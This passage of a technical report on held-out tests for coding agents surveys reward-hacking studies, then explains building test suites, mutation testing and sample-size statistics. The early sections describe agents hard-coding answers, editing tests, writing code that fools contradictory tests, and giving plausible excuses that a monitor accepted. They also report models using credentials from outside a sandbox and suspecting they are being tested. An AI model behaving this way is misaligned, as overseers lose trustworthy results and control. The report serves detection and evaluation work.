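The study compared four ways of detecting reward hacking:

- Held-out tests flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
- A file check flagged any change to the test files.
- A language model acting as judge read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.
- A human reviewed everything that any of the automatic methods had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest.

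In this scheme, a heuristic is a program that follows some method but does not solve the problem in general. In one example, Claude Code wrote a program that tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not as outright reward hacking, because it could also be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve.

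For nine of the problems, the tests themselves were at fault. They rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, and Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, and the human review sorted them as follows:

| Type of program | On the 145 sound problems | On the 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
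| Reward hack | 2 | 5 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 0 |
| Honest, but too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |

On the sound problems, a gap meant reward hacking in only two of nine cases. The four honest programs each failed just one held-out test, three because their correct method was too slow for the largest test and one because it missed an edge case. A developer would still want to know about all nine programs, so the held-out tests were useful for checking the software, even though they were a poor way to detect cheating.

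The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Six of Claude Code's heuristic programs on sound problems passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught three of them. The other three passed every test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same suite, so they shared its weaknesses.

Some programs that cheat still fail the visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three sound problems, but two of the three programs covered too few test cases to pass the visible suite. A method that looks only for programs with a perfect visible score misses these two. This matters to a researcher counting hacks, but little to a developer, who would reject the programs anyway.

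The file check was the least informative. Gemini CLI once rewrote the test script to remove its time limit, but its program was correct under the original script. In five other cases, it deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. None of these edits hid a faulty program.

### How good are model judges?

On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge caught every known hack and raised one false alarm. It also identified the honest programs among those that had failed a held-out test.

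The study's evidence for preferring judges over held-out tests is thin, however. Gabor and colleagues scored the judges on the programs from Codex and Claude Code, which contained only four hard-coded solutions to sound problems, so GPT-5's perfect detection rate is based on four cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed all four. No one read most of the programs that no method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in the counts.

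Cheating is harder to detect in larger tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) collected transcripts of agents that had certainly broken their instructions, and used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to check them for cheating. The two models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects where a fix can involve several files.

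In some of the cases the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task was to make the web framework Django use a new setting called `database` in place of the outdated `db`. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote code that correctly preferred the new setting. After that code failed a deliberately wrong test, the agent changed it to prefer the old setting and justified this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation. The program would have failed a held-out test that supplied both settings and checked which one took effect, because a test result does not depend on how the agent explains its code.

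Held-out tests are therefore better than judges at establishing that a program is wrong, while a judge can suggest whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Tests also cost less to run, and persuasive text in the code can't change their results.

### When honest programs can't pass

The agents cheated at a far higher rate on the nine ambiguous problems than on the 145 sound ones. Codex hard-coded answers on four ambiguous problems and one sound one, Claude Code on three of each, and Gemini CLI on two ambiguous problems and no sound ones.

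One of these problems gives a number N and asks for any pair of whole numbers (A, M) with a certain property. For N = 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying that answer into its program. Gabor and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether this counts as misbehaviour, and nine problems are too few for a reliable rate. But the result suggests checking whether a program could have passed the visible tests without copying answers from them before blaming an agent for a gap.

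*ImpossibleBench* makes such tests on purpose. The researchers took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification. The one-off version changes a single expected value. For example, a function that should return 2 for some input now has to return 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that demands a different result for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that still passed with the original bug fix or with no fix at all.

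The agents can read and edit the tests and have up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. For the main results, they are instructed to stop and report a flawed test rather than change the code to pass it. An agent that passes has therefore violated the specification or its instructions. This means that hidden tests aren't needed to detect cheating, and an honest but slightly wrong solution can't be mistaken for it.

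Some of the agents passed by editing the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the tested input. Some programs counted how often a test had called a function and returned a different answer the second time. In one Django task, GPT-5 created a type of error code that compares as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed.

GPT-5 appears in both studies, and its results show how much a hacking rate depends on the setting. The model dates from August 2025 and is several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they are useful for comparing methods.

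| Study and tasks | What was wrong with the tests | GPT-5 runs counted as hacking or cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues, 145 contest problems | nothing | 0.7% |
| Gabor and colleagues, 9 contest problems | valid answers rejected or statement contradicted | 44% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, contest problems | one wrong value | 2.9% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, contest problems, loose instructions | contradictory tests | 92% |
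| *ImpossibleBench*, contest problems, strict instructions | contradictory tests | 1% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, real software bugs | contradictory tests | 54% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, real software bugs | one wrong value | 76% |

The loose instructions forbade editing the tests but did not tell the model what to do if a test was wrong. Adding that guidance almost eliminated cheating on the contest problems. It helped much less with the real software bugs, where GPT-5 still passed 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones. Letting GPT-5 abandon the task and ask for human help cut that figure to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

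Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

These rates measure how readily an agent breaks the rules when nothing else will work, not how often its ordinary programs are wrong. An agent that always stops and reports a contradictory test would score a perfect 0%, but it could still write the SQL program above.

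### Hidden tests in system cards

Some of the system cards that AI companies publish to report their testing of new models include hidden-test results. Gabor and colleagues compare their own figures with those in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that invite reward hacking, then checked the results with hidden tests and a classifier that automatically detects hacking. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, failed the hidden tests 5% of the time, and the classifier flagged it 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

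The improvement looks large, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The card does not make clear whether the 5% is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. On EVILGENIE's sound problems, 4.2% of all Claude Code's submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Counting only the submissions that passed the visible tests, the rate was 8.7%, about twice as high. A third of these failures were honest mistakes. Outsiders can't tell how many of the failures Anthropic reported were also honest mistakes because, as Gabor and colleagues point out, Anthropic did not release the tasks or publish data on the accuracy of its two detection methods.

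Anthropic has also tested models on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this spring 2026 model had a hacking rate of 37.5% with no special instructions and 20.0% when told not to hack. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates are far higher than the 1% for Sonnet 4.5, but the 1% comes from a different kind of task, so the difference does not show that the newer models cheat more.

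The newest comparable results concern a different kind of rule-breaking. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

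Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low rate in a test scenario may partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested. Held-out tests avoid some of this difficulty when the question is whether one particular program works, because they run on the code the agent delivered.

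## How are held-out tests built from a specification?

To build a held-out suite, test writers turn each requirement in the specification into tests and then check those tests. A correct program should pass them all, faulty programs should fail some of them, and every test should check something the specification requires. A tiny version of the SQL task illustrates these steps.

### A worked example in SQL

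Suppose an agent has to build a database from a specification with six numbered items:

> 1. `SELECT` returns the listed columns of every row.
> 2. `JOIN ... ON` pairs each row of the first table with every row of the second that meets the condition. An empty value never equals anything.
> 3. `GROUP BY` merges all rows with the same value in the named column into one row, and `COUNT(*)` gives the number of rows merged.
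> 4. `HAVING` removes the groups that do not meet its condition.
> 5. A query can use all of these together. `JOIN` runs first, then `GROUP BY`, `HAVING` and `SELECT`, each on the result of the one before.
> 6. A query that names a column missing from its tables returns an error.

The tests use two tables. In `employees`, Ana and Ben are in department 1, Cal is in department 2, and Dee has no department, so her `dept_id` is empty. In `departments`, department 1 is Sales, 2 is Legal and 3 is Press.

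The test author first lists the specification's requirements, and there are more of these than numbered items. Item 2 alone contains at least three: all of a row's matches must appear, a row without a match must not appear, and an empty value matches nothing. The author writes a test for every requirement, then adds tests that combine features and tests of invalid queries.

| Test | Query | Expected result | Based on |
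|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | `SELECT name FROM employees` | Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 |
| Join | `SELECT employees.name, departments.name FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept_id = id` | (Ana, Sales), (Ben, Sales), (Cal, Legal) | 2 |
| Groups | `SELECT dept_id, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY dept_id` | (1, 2), (2, 1), (empty, 1) | 3 |
| Filter | `SELECT dept_id, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY dept_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` | (1, 2) | 4 |
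| Combined query | `SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*) FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept_id = id GROUP BY departments.name HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` | (Sales, 2) | 1 to 5 |
| Unknown column | `SELECT salary FROM employees` | error | 6 |
| Missing table | `SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY departments.name` | error | 6 |

The specification sets no row order, so the tests accept the rows in any order.

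Four features allow only a handful of combinations, but 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so for most software the test author has to choose which ones to test. The most useful combinations are probably those in which one feature needs information from another, as when a query groups by a column that only the join supplies. The C compiler task in SpecBench has 88 composition tests. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that reads the members of a structure inside a loop while doing pointer arithmetic.

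Next, the author runs every test on a reference implementation, here an established database such as SQLite. If SQLite fails a test, either the test is wrong or SQLite departs from the specification, and the author has to find out which. A pass proves only that the test can be satisfied. If the author had mistakenly required alphabetical order, SQLite might return the rows that way, and nobody would notice that the test was unfair.

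The author also needs to know whether the tests reject faulty programs. In mutation testing, the author runs the suite on mutants, which are copies of the reference implementation with one deliberate fault each.

| Fault in the mutant | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `HAVING` treats `>` as `>=` | filter, combined query |
| After a join, `GROUP BY` looks for columns only in the first table | combined query |
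| An unknown column returns empty values instead of an error | unknown column, missing table |
| `JOIN` stops at the first match for each row of the first table | none |

Only the combined query catches the grouping fault, which is the one that real agents built into their databases in SpecBench. No test catches the faulty join, because every employee belongs to at most one department, so the join never needs a second match. A query that starts from `departments` would catch it, because Sales has to match both Ana and Ben. A tool that only recorded which lines the tests run would have reported the join as fully tested.

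Some changes don't affect behaviour. A join that reads the tables in another order returns the same rows, and since any order is acceptable, no test should reject it. The author has to recognise these equivalent mutants and ignore them.

The last step is to trace each held-out test back to the specification. Suppose a draft test adds Eve, who also has no department, and requires the grouping query to return one row that counts both Dee and Eve. SQL databases do this, so SQLite passes. But under item 2 an empty value never equals anything, and a programmer who applied that rule to grouping would return two rows. The author can drop the test or add a sentence about grouping empty values to the specification before the agent starts work. Neither the reference implementation nor the mutants would have revealed this problem.

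### Where the tests can come from

An author rarely has to write every test from nothing. The available sources have quite different blind spots:

| Source | Good at exposing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one pool of tests | answers copied from the visible tests | anything the whole pool leaves out |
| Combinations of visibly tested features | features that work only in isolation | invalid input, and features with no visible test |
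| Developers' tests from a merged fix | failure to fix the reported problem | mistakes that the developer did not think of |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | differences in behaviour on the chosen inputs | faults that the reference shares |
| Independent conformance suite | misreadings of a published standard | parts of the standard that the suite skips, and requirements specific to the project |
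| User scenarios judged by a model | tasks that a user could not complete | wrong results that look plausible to the judge |

Splitting a pool of tests at random takes the least work, but the hidden tests then miss whatever the pool misses. If every SQL test in the pool covers a single feature, for example, no hidden test will join two tables and then group the result. EVILGENIE, by Gabor and colleagues, split its test suites at random, and its hidden tests had the same gaps as the full suites.

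Developers usually add tests when they fix a bug, and SWE-bench uses those tests as its hidden ones. Benchmark builders can easily confirm that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the new. But developers wrote them to check one known fix, not to tell right fixes from wrong ones in general. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The developer's fix converts the password to a string first, but the developer's test uses a password that is already a string, so 25 patches from coding agents passed without the conversion.

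Yu and colleagues count those 25 patches as wrong. This seems a little harsh, since the request as they summarise it does not mention passwords of any other type. The requirement follows from how environment variables work, and whether that is close enough to the specification is a judgement call. Developers' tests can also be too strict. A fix in the astronomy library Astropy replaced a confusing error message, and the accompanying test requires the new message word for word, so it would reject an equally clear message with different wording.

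Test writers can run a reference implementation on any input to get the expected result, which gets around the oracle problem. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and asks for a new program that behaves the same way. Other agents create the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it does. The 200 tasks include FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the hidden suites contain 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task, and run 79.7% of the original programs' lines on average.

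Even suites of this size leave a fifth of the code unexecuted. Recording what a program does also turns its accidental behavior into requirements. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) reused most of these suites and found 20 programs whose resulting specification included the exact source line of an error, such as a crash at line 24 of a particular file. A correct new program need not crash there or even have that file. They removed the cases they noticed and accept that subtler ones may remain.

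An independent conformance suite avoids some of these problems because it was written to check a standard, without any particular program in mind. If an agent and a project's own test author misread the standard in the same way, such a suite may be the only one that reveals the mistake. The suite still needs to be checked against the list of requirements to see whether it covers each one. Anyone who had listed "reject invalid programs" as a requirement for Claude's C Compiler would have noticed that no test in the GCC torture suite covered it.

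### StrongDM's scenarios

The software company StrongDM uses a looser kind of held-out test. In February 2026, its co-founder and chief technology officer described a team whose rules forbid humans to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team's early agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing any work. Agents could also rewrite tests in the codebase to match their code.

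The team replaced them with scenarios. A scenario is a story about a user trying to get something done. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, much like held-out data in machine learning. A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would probably satisfy the user. The overall score, which McCarthy calls satisfaction, is the fraction of runs that probably would.

The product manages users' permissions across other companies' services, so testing it against the real services would be slow and sometimes risky. The team built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, and McCarthy reports running thousands of scenarios an hour against them. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that coding agents built the imitations from the services' public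 documentation, with popular client libraries as the standard of compatibility. He traces the scenarios to an approach the software tester Cem Kaner described in 2003.

Scenarios suit requirements that are hard to write as exact results, such as those for StrongDM's software, which contains language models whose output varies from run to run. They would be a poor replacement for exact tests of the SQL database, because a judge could easily accept a plausible table with one wrong count. The software can also satisfy every scenario and still fail in use if, for example, the imitation of Slack differs from the real one.

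All the results are StrongDM's own, without defect counts or an error rate for the judge. The error rate matters a lot because wrongly accepted runs inflate satisfaction. If 90% of runs are good and the judge accepts half of the bad ones, satisfaction comes out at 95% instead of 90%.

These scenarios are also probably not held out in the sense used so far. McCarthy describes specifications and scenarios that together drive the agents until the code converges, and Willison describes simulated testers that constantly run scenarios against systems still being built. If the results go back to the coding agents, the scenarios are part of the optimisation loop, wherever the team stores them. The team could easily add a separate set that runs only on finished versions.

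### Strengthening an existing suite

Yu and colleagues developed SWE-ABS to improve existing test suites. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that humans had checked. For each task, GPT-5 reads the bug report, the correct patch and the developer's tests, then writes more tests. It then reviews its own tests for anything specific to that patch, such as the exact text of an error message or a fixed order that the report does not require. SWE-ABS keeps only the tests that the correct patch passes.

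The next stage looks for relevant code that no test runs. It uses program slicing, which starts from the lines the patch changed and follows dependencies in both directions. Suppose a patch changes how a shop calculates a price. The slice includes the earlier line that reads the tax rate, because the price depends on it, and the later branch that gives free delivery above a certain price. It leaves out unrelated lines nearby. A coverage tool lists the lines in the slice that the tests never reach, and GPT-5 writes tests to reach them. To keep the analysis manageable, the slice stays within a single function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the program.

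A test can run faulty code without detecting the fault, so SWE-ABS also uses mutants. Traditional mutation tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. GPT-5 instead writes wrong patches that a programmer might plausibly submit and that pass the developer's tests. Three language models then vote on whether each patch concerns the reported bug and whether it behaves differently from the correct patch. GPT-5 writes a new test to reject any wrong patch that passes the improved suite, and loosens any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the correct one.

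Yu and colleagues count a task as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one coding agent's patch that the old tests had accepted. In the first stage, a model shown the correct patch wrote extra tests, which strengthened 190 of the 500 tasks. Slicing, which aimed to reach more lines of code, raised the total only to 198. Showing the model plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. The first stage therefore produced most of the benefit, and the wrong patches produced most of the rest.

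A stronger suite may also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that, despite the automatic review, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks still depended on details of the correct patch. These tests would have rejected some valid programs, so they corrected them before reporting the final figures.

### Checking that the specification supports the tests

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, approaches the tracing problem by starting with the tests. These come from the histories of open-source projects, so they existed before the specifications did. A feature develops over two to ten stages, each extending the one before. The agent gets one stage at a time and builds on its own earlier code, while hidden tests check the result of each stage.

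The researchers rebuilt the project's code as it stood before and after every stage. Tests of new behaviour must fail on the earlier version and pass on the later one, and tests of existing behaviour must pass on both. This resembles mutation testing but takes less work, because the only mutant is the program without the feature. The check catches tests that always pass, but it misses tests that a half-finished feature would also pass.

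A model then writes the specification from the code change and the tests, and it can easily leave out something the tests depend on. For example, if a hidden test calls a function named `runAndWait` and the specification only describes waiting for a task to finish, an agent that picks another name will fail. Each specification therefore includes an interface contract, which lists the names, parameters, constants and error messages that a caller needs. A program scans the tests for names that appear in neither the description nor the contract, and the researchers revise the specification wherever it finds one.

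The scan can't detect behaviour that is missing from the specification. To find such gaps, the researchers ran several models on 100 candidate tasks and checked the results for failures that were not the agent's fault. They excluded seven tasks, five of them because the tests for the complete feature required behaviour that the specification left out. They then checked the remaining candidates by hand and kept 73.

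They later looked at 60 stages where an agent's own tests addressed every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The first author looked for the source of the first failed check in each stage and found one every time. In 34 cases a specification stated the requirement outright, in 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the code the agent started with. When an agent extends existing software, the existing code is evidently part of the specification, so a check can legitimately be based on it.

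Even when the contract is complete, the hidden tests may not compile against the agent's code. This happened in 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, and Wang and colleagues blame the agents for all but eight of these failures. About three quarters of the missing names were in the current specification or an earlier one. The agent had made a real mistake, but the suite could not test the rest of its work. ProgramBench avoids this problem by testing only a finished program's inputs and outputs, which is possible for command-line tools but less convenient for a library.

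### Can coding agents write the suite?

Writing all these tests by hand takes a lot of work, so an obvious idea is to have a second agent write the held-out suite from the specification. Egashira and colleagues built TestSuiteBench in October 2026 to measure how well this works on 165 of the ProgramBench programs. For each program, an agent gets a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and has up to six hours to write a complete test suite without seeing any implementation.

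The benchmark runs the suite on the original program and on an average of 74 mutants. To make the mutants, the researchers matched each section of the specification with the existing tests that check it and chose up to six per section. A coding agent then altered the original program to break the behaviour behind each chosen test, and the researchers kept and refined the most precise results. Of the final mutants, 73% failed exactly one test in the existing suite, which typically has 679 tests. The researchers wanted this precision because a mutant that crashed on starting would fail every test, so catching it would show almost nothing about a suite's quality.

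But a mutant can be precise only because it is tied to the inputs in the existing test. An early version of one mutant failed only if the user entered three website addresses with the exact names used in that test. Someone else could write a thorough test of three addresses without using those names, and so miss the bug. The researchers therefore told the agent to break the underlying logic, and the revised mutant keeps only the first of any three addresses.

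Each suite has two scores: validity, the share of its tests that the original program passes, and the mutation score, the share of mutants that its valid tests catch. For comparison, the same agents also wrote the programs from the same specifications.

| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Existing tests that the model's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
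| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best suites caught little more than half of the mutants, and those written by four of the six models caught less than 40%. Most of the tests were correct, so a developer who ran such a suite on a good program would see almost every test pass and might reasonably conclude that the program was well tested.

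Uncertainty about the right answers does not explain the low scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The researchers tried this with only one model, but the result fits the individual failures they describe. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. Sol missed the fault because it tested only one file, while Opus tested two and caught it.

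Sometimes a test uses the right input but its check is too weak. Another ast-grep mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed too.

Larger suites did better. Opus wrote about 9% fewer tests than the existing suites contain, while Sol wrote 80% fewer. Giving Sol more time to reason raised its score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest. Opus alone caught 54% of all the mutants, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this only to 59%. Different models tend to miss the same things, as the judges in Iyengar's study did. If the three models' misses had been unrelated, about 18% of the mutants would have escaped all three suites, but 41% did.

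The quality of the specification matters too. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specification and 4.0% when it worked from the documentation. The comparison somewhat favours the benchmark's specification, because the mutants break behaviour it describes, and the official documentation may not mention all of that behaviour. But what most real projects have is closer to the official documentation.

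These percentages measure how many artificial mutants a suite catches, not the share of real bugs it would catch. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, and the researchers selected mutants that are hard to notice, whereas real programs often have several faults at once, some of them obvious. The researchers also discarded any mutant that its target test failed to catch, so the existing suites score 100% by construction. The figures are better evidence of how the models compare and which kinds of test the models leave out.

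An agent that tests its own program can also make the same mistake twice. If it believes that empty values form separate groups, it will write that into both the database and the test. In *FEATUREARC*, where ten agents checked their own work, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's last tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests barely predicted whether a stage would pass the hidden ones. At a minimum, a different agent should write the held-out suite from the specification, without access to the first agent's code or tests.

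A second agent is still likely to miss combinations and edge cases, and mutants are a practical way to find the gaps. Opus tried making mutants without being told to in 33 of the 165 TestSuiteBench tasks, and Sol never did. Egashira and colleagues did not test whether requiring mutants would raise the scores. The SWE-ABS results suggest it might, since GPT-5 wrote noticeably stronger tests once it had a specific wrong program to reject.

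## How many held-out tests are enough, and which tests should the agent see?

About 60 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of all such tests. A fault that affects 1% takes about 300 tests to catch with the same probability. Most suites need more because many of their tests resemble each other. Showing the agent some of the tests usually helps it write a better program, but once it has worked on them, they are no longer independent evidence that the program works.

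### How benchmarks split their tests

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues show the agent an average of 59 tests per task and hold back 93. The balance varies a lot between tasks. The C compiler has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones, the SQL database has 15 and 11, and the WebAssembly interpreter, which runs a compact code format designed for web browsers, has 159 and 61. The task table has 31 rows, although the benchmark has 30 tasks, and the rows sum to 1,733 visible and 2,749 held-out tests rather than the stated 1,779 and 2,783. Averages taken from the rows would be 56 and 89, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

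*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds back a larger share of its tests, 90%. Its agents build software such as parsers and interpreters from published standards in MoonBit, a new programming language. They can run the other 10% of the tests while they work, and they can submit again if they fail the hidden ones.

Other researchers use far fewer tests. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make existing applications run faster, typically with two public inputs and four private ones. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), an agent has to work out a program from eight examples of its inputs and outputs. The researchers check the result on 15 more examples, after removing any input that appears in both sets. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) applies the method to tool-using AI agents and hides 30% to 60% of the tests, depending on how complicated the specification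 is.

| Benchmark | Visible tests per task | Held-out tests per task |
|---|---|---|
| SpecBench, average | 59 | 93 |
| SpecBench, C compiler | 46 | 299 |
| SpecBench, WebAssembly interpreter | 159 | 61 |
| SpecBench, SQL database | 15 | 11 |
| EVILGENIE | the rest of the pool | 30% of the pool, at most 10 |
| SWE-AGI, 98 to 8,221 tests in all | 10% | 90% |
| TDAD | 40% to 70% | 30% to 60% |
| *Agentic Reverse Engineering* | 8 | 15 |
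| AgentSWE, building or extending an agent | 2 | 6 |
| *Accelerate Bench* | typically 2 | typically 4 |
| ProgramBench | none | 224 to 14,645, median 770 |
| Zero2Repo | none | 80 to 585 |

The percentages are a poor guide to a suite's strength because the pools differ so much in size. Thirty percent of a 20-test pool is 6 tests, while 90% of SWE-AGI's largest suite is about 7,400. The counts are not fully comparable either, because one AgentSWE case can exercise several requirements and one *Accelerate Bench* input can be an entire airflow simulation. These small suites therefore check more than their size suggests.

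An agent given no visible tests may still have plenty of guidance. In ProgramBench, the agent can make as many visible tests as it likes by running the original program on any input and comparing the output with that of its own program.

### How likely is a suite to catch a fault?

Suppose that a fault would make a fraction q of all possible tests fail, and that the test author picks n of those tests at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one test fails is

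1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of tests that the fault affects | Chance that 10 tests catch it | Chance that 93 tests catch it | Chance that 299 tests catch it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 61% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 26% | 2,995 |

When q is small, the last column is close to 3/q. A 95% chance of catching the fault requires (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is about −q.

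Ten held-out tests will catch a program that is broadly wrong but will often miss a narrower fault. In EVILGENIE, for instance, each honest program that Gabor and colleagues flagged had failed only one test in the pool. A random split that holds out at most 30% of the pool leaves that test visible to the agent at least 70% of the time.

The same formula can limit how often a program fails in use, provided that the tests are a random sample of that use. If the program passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which a clean pass would have had only a 5% chance:

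1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The bound is 26% after 10 tests, 3.2% after 93 and 1.0% after 299. The approximation is a little high for 10 tests, at 30%. A database that answers 10,000 queries a day could pass 299 tests drawn from real queries and still get 1% of its answers wrong, or about 100 a day.

### The margin of error on a gap

Another set of tests of the same kind would have given slightly different visible and held-out scores, and so a different gap. If the tests in each suite are independent random samples, the standard error of the gap is

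√( v(1 − v)/n_V + h(1 − h)/n_H )

where v and h are the two pass rates, and n_V and n_H are the numbers of visible and held-out tests. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error.

The average suite sizes in SpecBench are 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests. At those sizes, a program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 30 points, and the standard error is 6.4 points. The margin is about 13 points either way, so the underlying gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 points.

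The formula probably overstates the uncertainty in the visible score. The agent revises its program until it does well on the visible tests, so it might have reached 90% on a different set too. If we treat the visible score as exact, the margin shrinks to 10 points, all of it from the held-out suite. Adding held-out tests is therefore a better way to reduce the margin than adding visible ones.

The margin is very wide for a suite as small as the SQL database's. A database that passes 4 of the 11 held-out tests has a pass rate of 36%, give or take about 28 points. That is enough to show that it has serious problems, but not to tell whether it is better or worse than one that passes six.

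Adding more tests per task doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between tasks or runs. This hardly matters to a developer who has one finished program to accept or reject, but it matters a lot to someone choosing an agent. In Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues ran each agent once on each of 17 tasks. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, solving 15 tasks (88%). If the tasks were a random sample of similar projects, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 97%. The same model solved 12 tasks in OpenCode, but the three-task difference could easily be due to chance.

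### Why related tests count for less

All these formulas treat tests as independent, but tests of related behaviour tend to pass or fail together. In SpecBench, for example, Claude's C Compiler failed about 50 held-out tests, and nearly all of them were among the 61 tests of invalid C. If SpecBench had included 6 tests of invalid C instead of 61, the same compiler would have scored about 97% instead of 83.3%.

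Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If n tests fall into groups of m, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Here ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. It is 0 if the tests in a group have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With 93 tests in groups of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the suite is worth about 17 independent tests, and the margin on its pass rate is more than twice as wide.

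Most test authors won't know ρ, but they can count the separate requirements their tests cover. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on multiplayer game software, makes this easier by mapping 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to the requirements they check. With such a mapping, an author can see which requirements have many tests and which have none. In most suites, adding a test for an untested requirement will be more useful than adding another for one that already has many.

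### Designed tests are not a sample of use

Test authors look for inputs that are likely to cause trouble, so their tests are good at finding faults but poor for estimating how often users will see them. Suppose a date parser rejects 29 February in leap years. An author who thinks of leap years can find the fault with one test, while a suite of random dates would need about 4,400 tests for a 95% chance of including that date, because it comes up once in 1,461 days.

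Test suites of the same size can differ a lot in strength. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared six sources of tests on 41 recent programming-contest problems. A coding agent's suites did better than those from the other five sources, including one that generated the same number of inputs at random, at every number of inputs tried. The advantage could have been due to chance with 20 inputs per problem, but it was clearer with 50.

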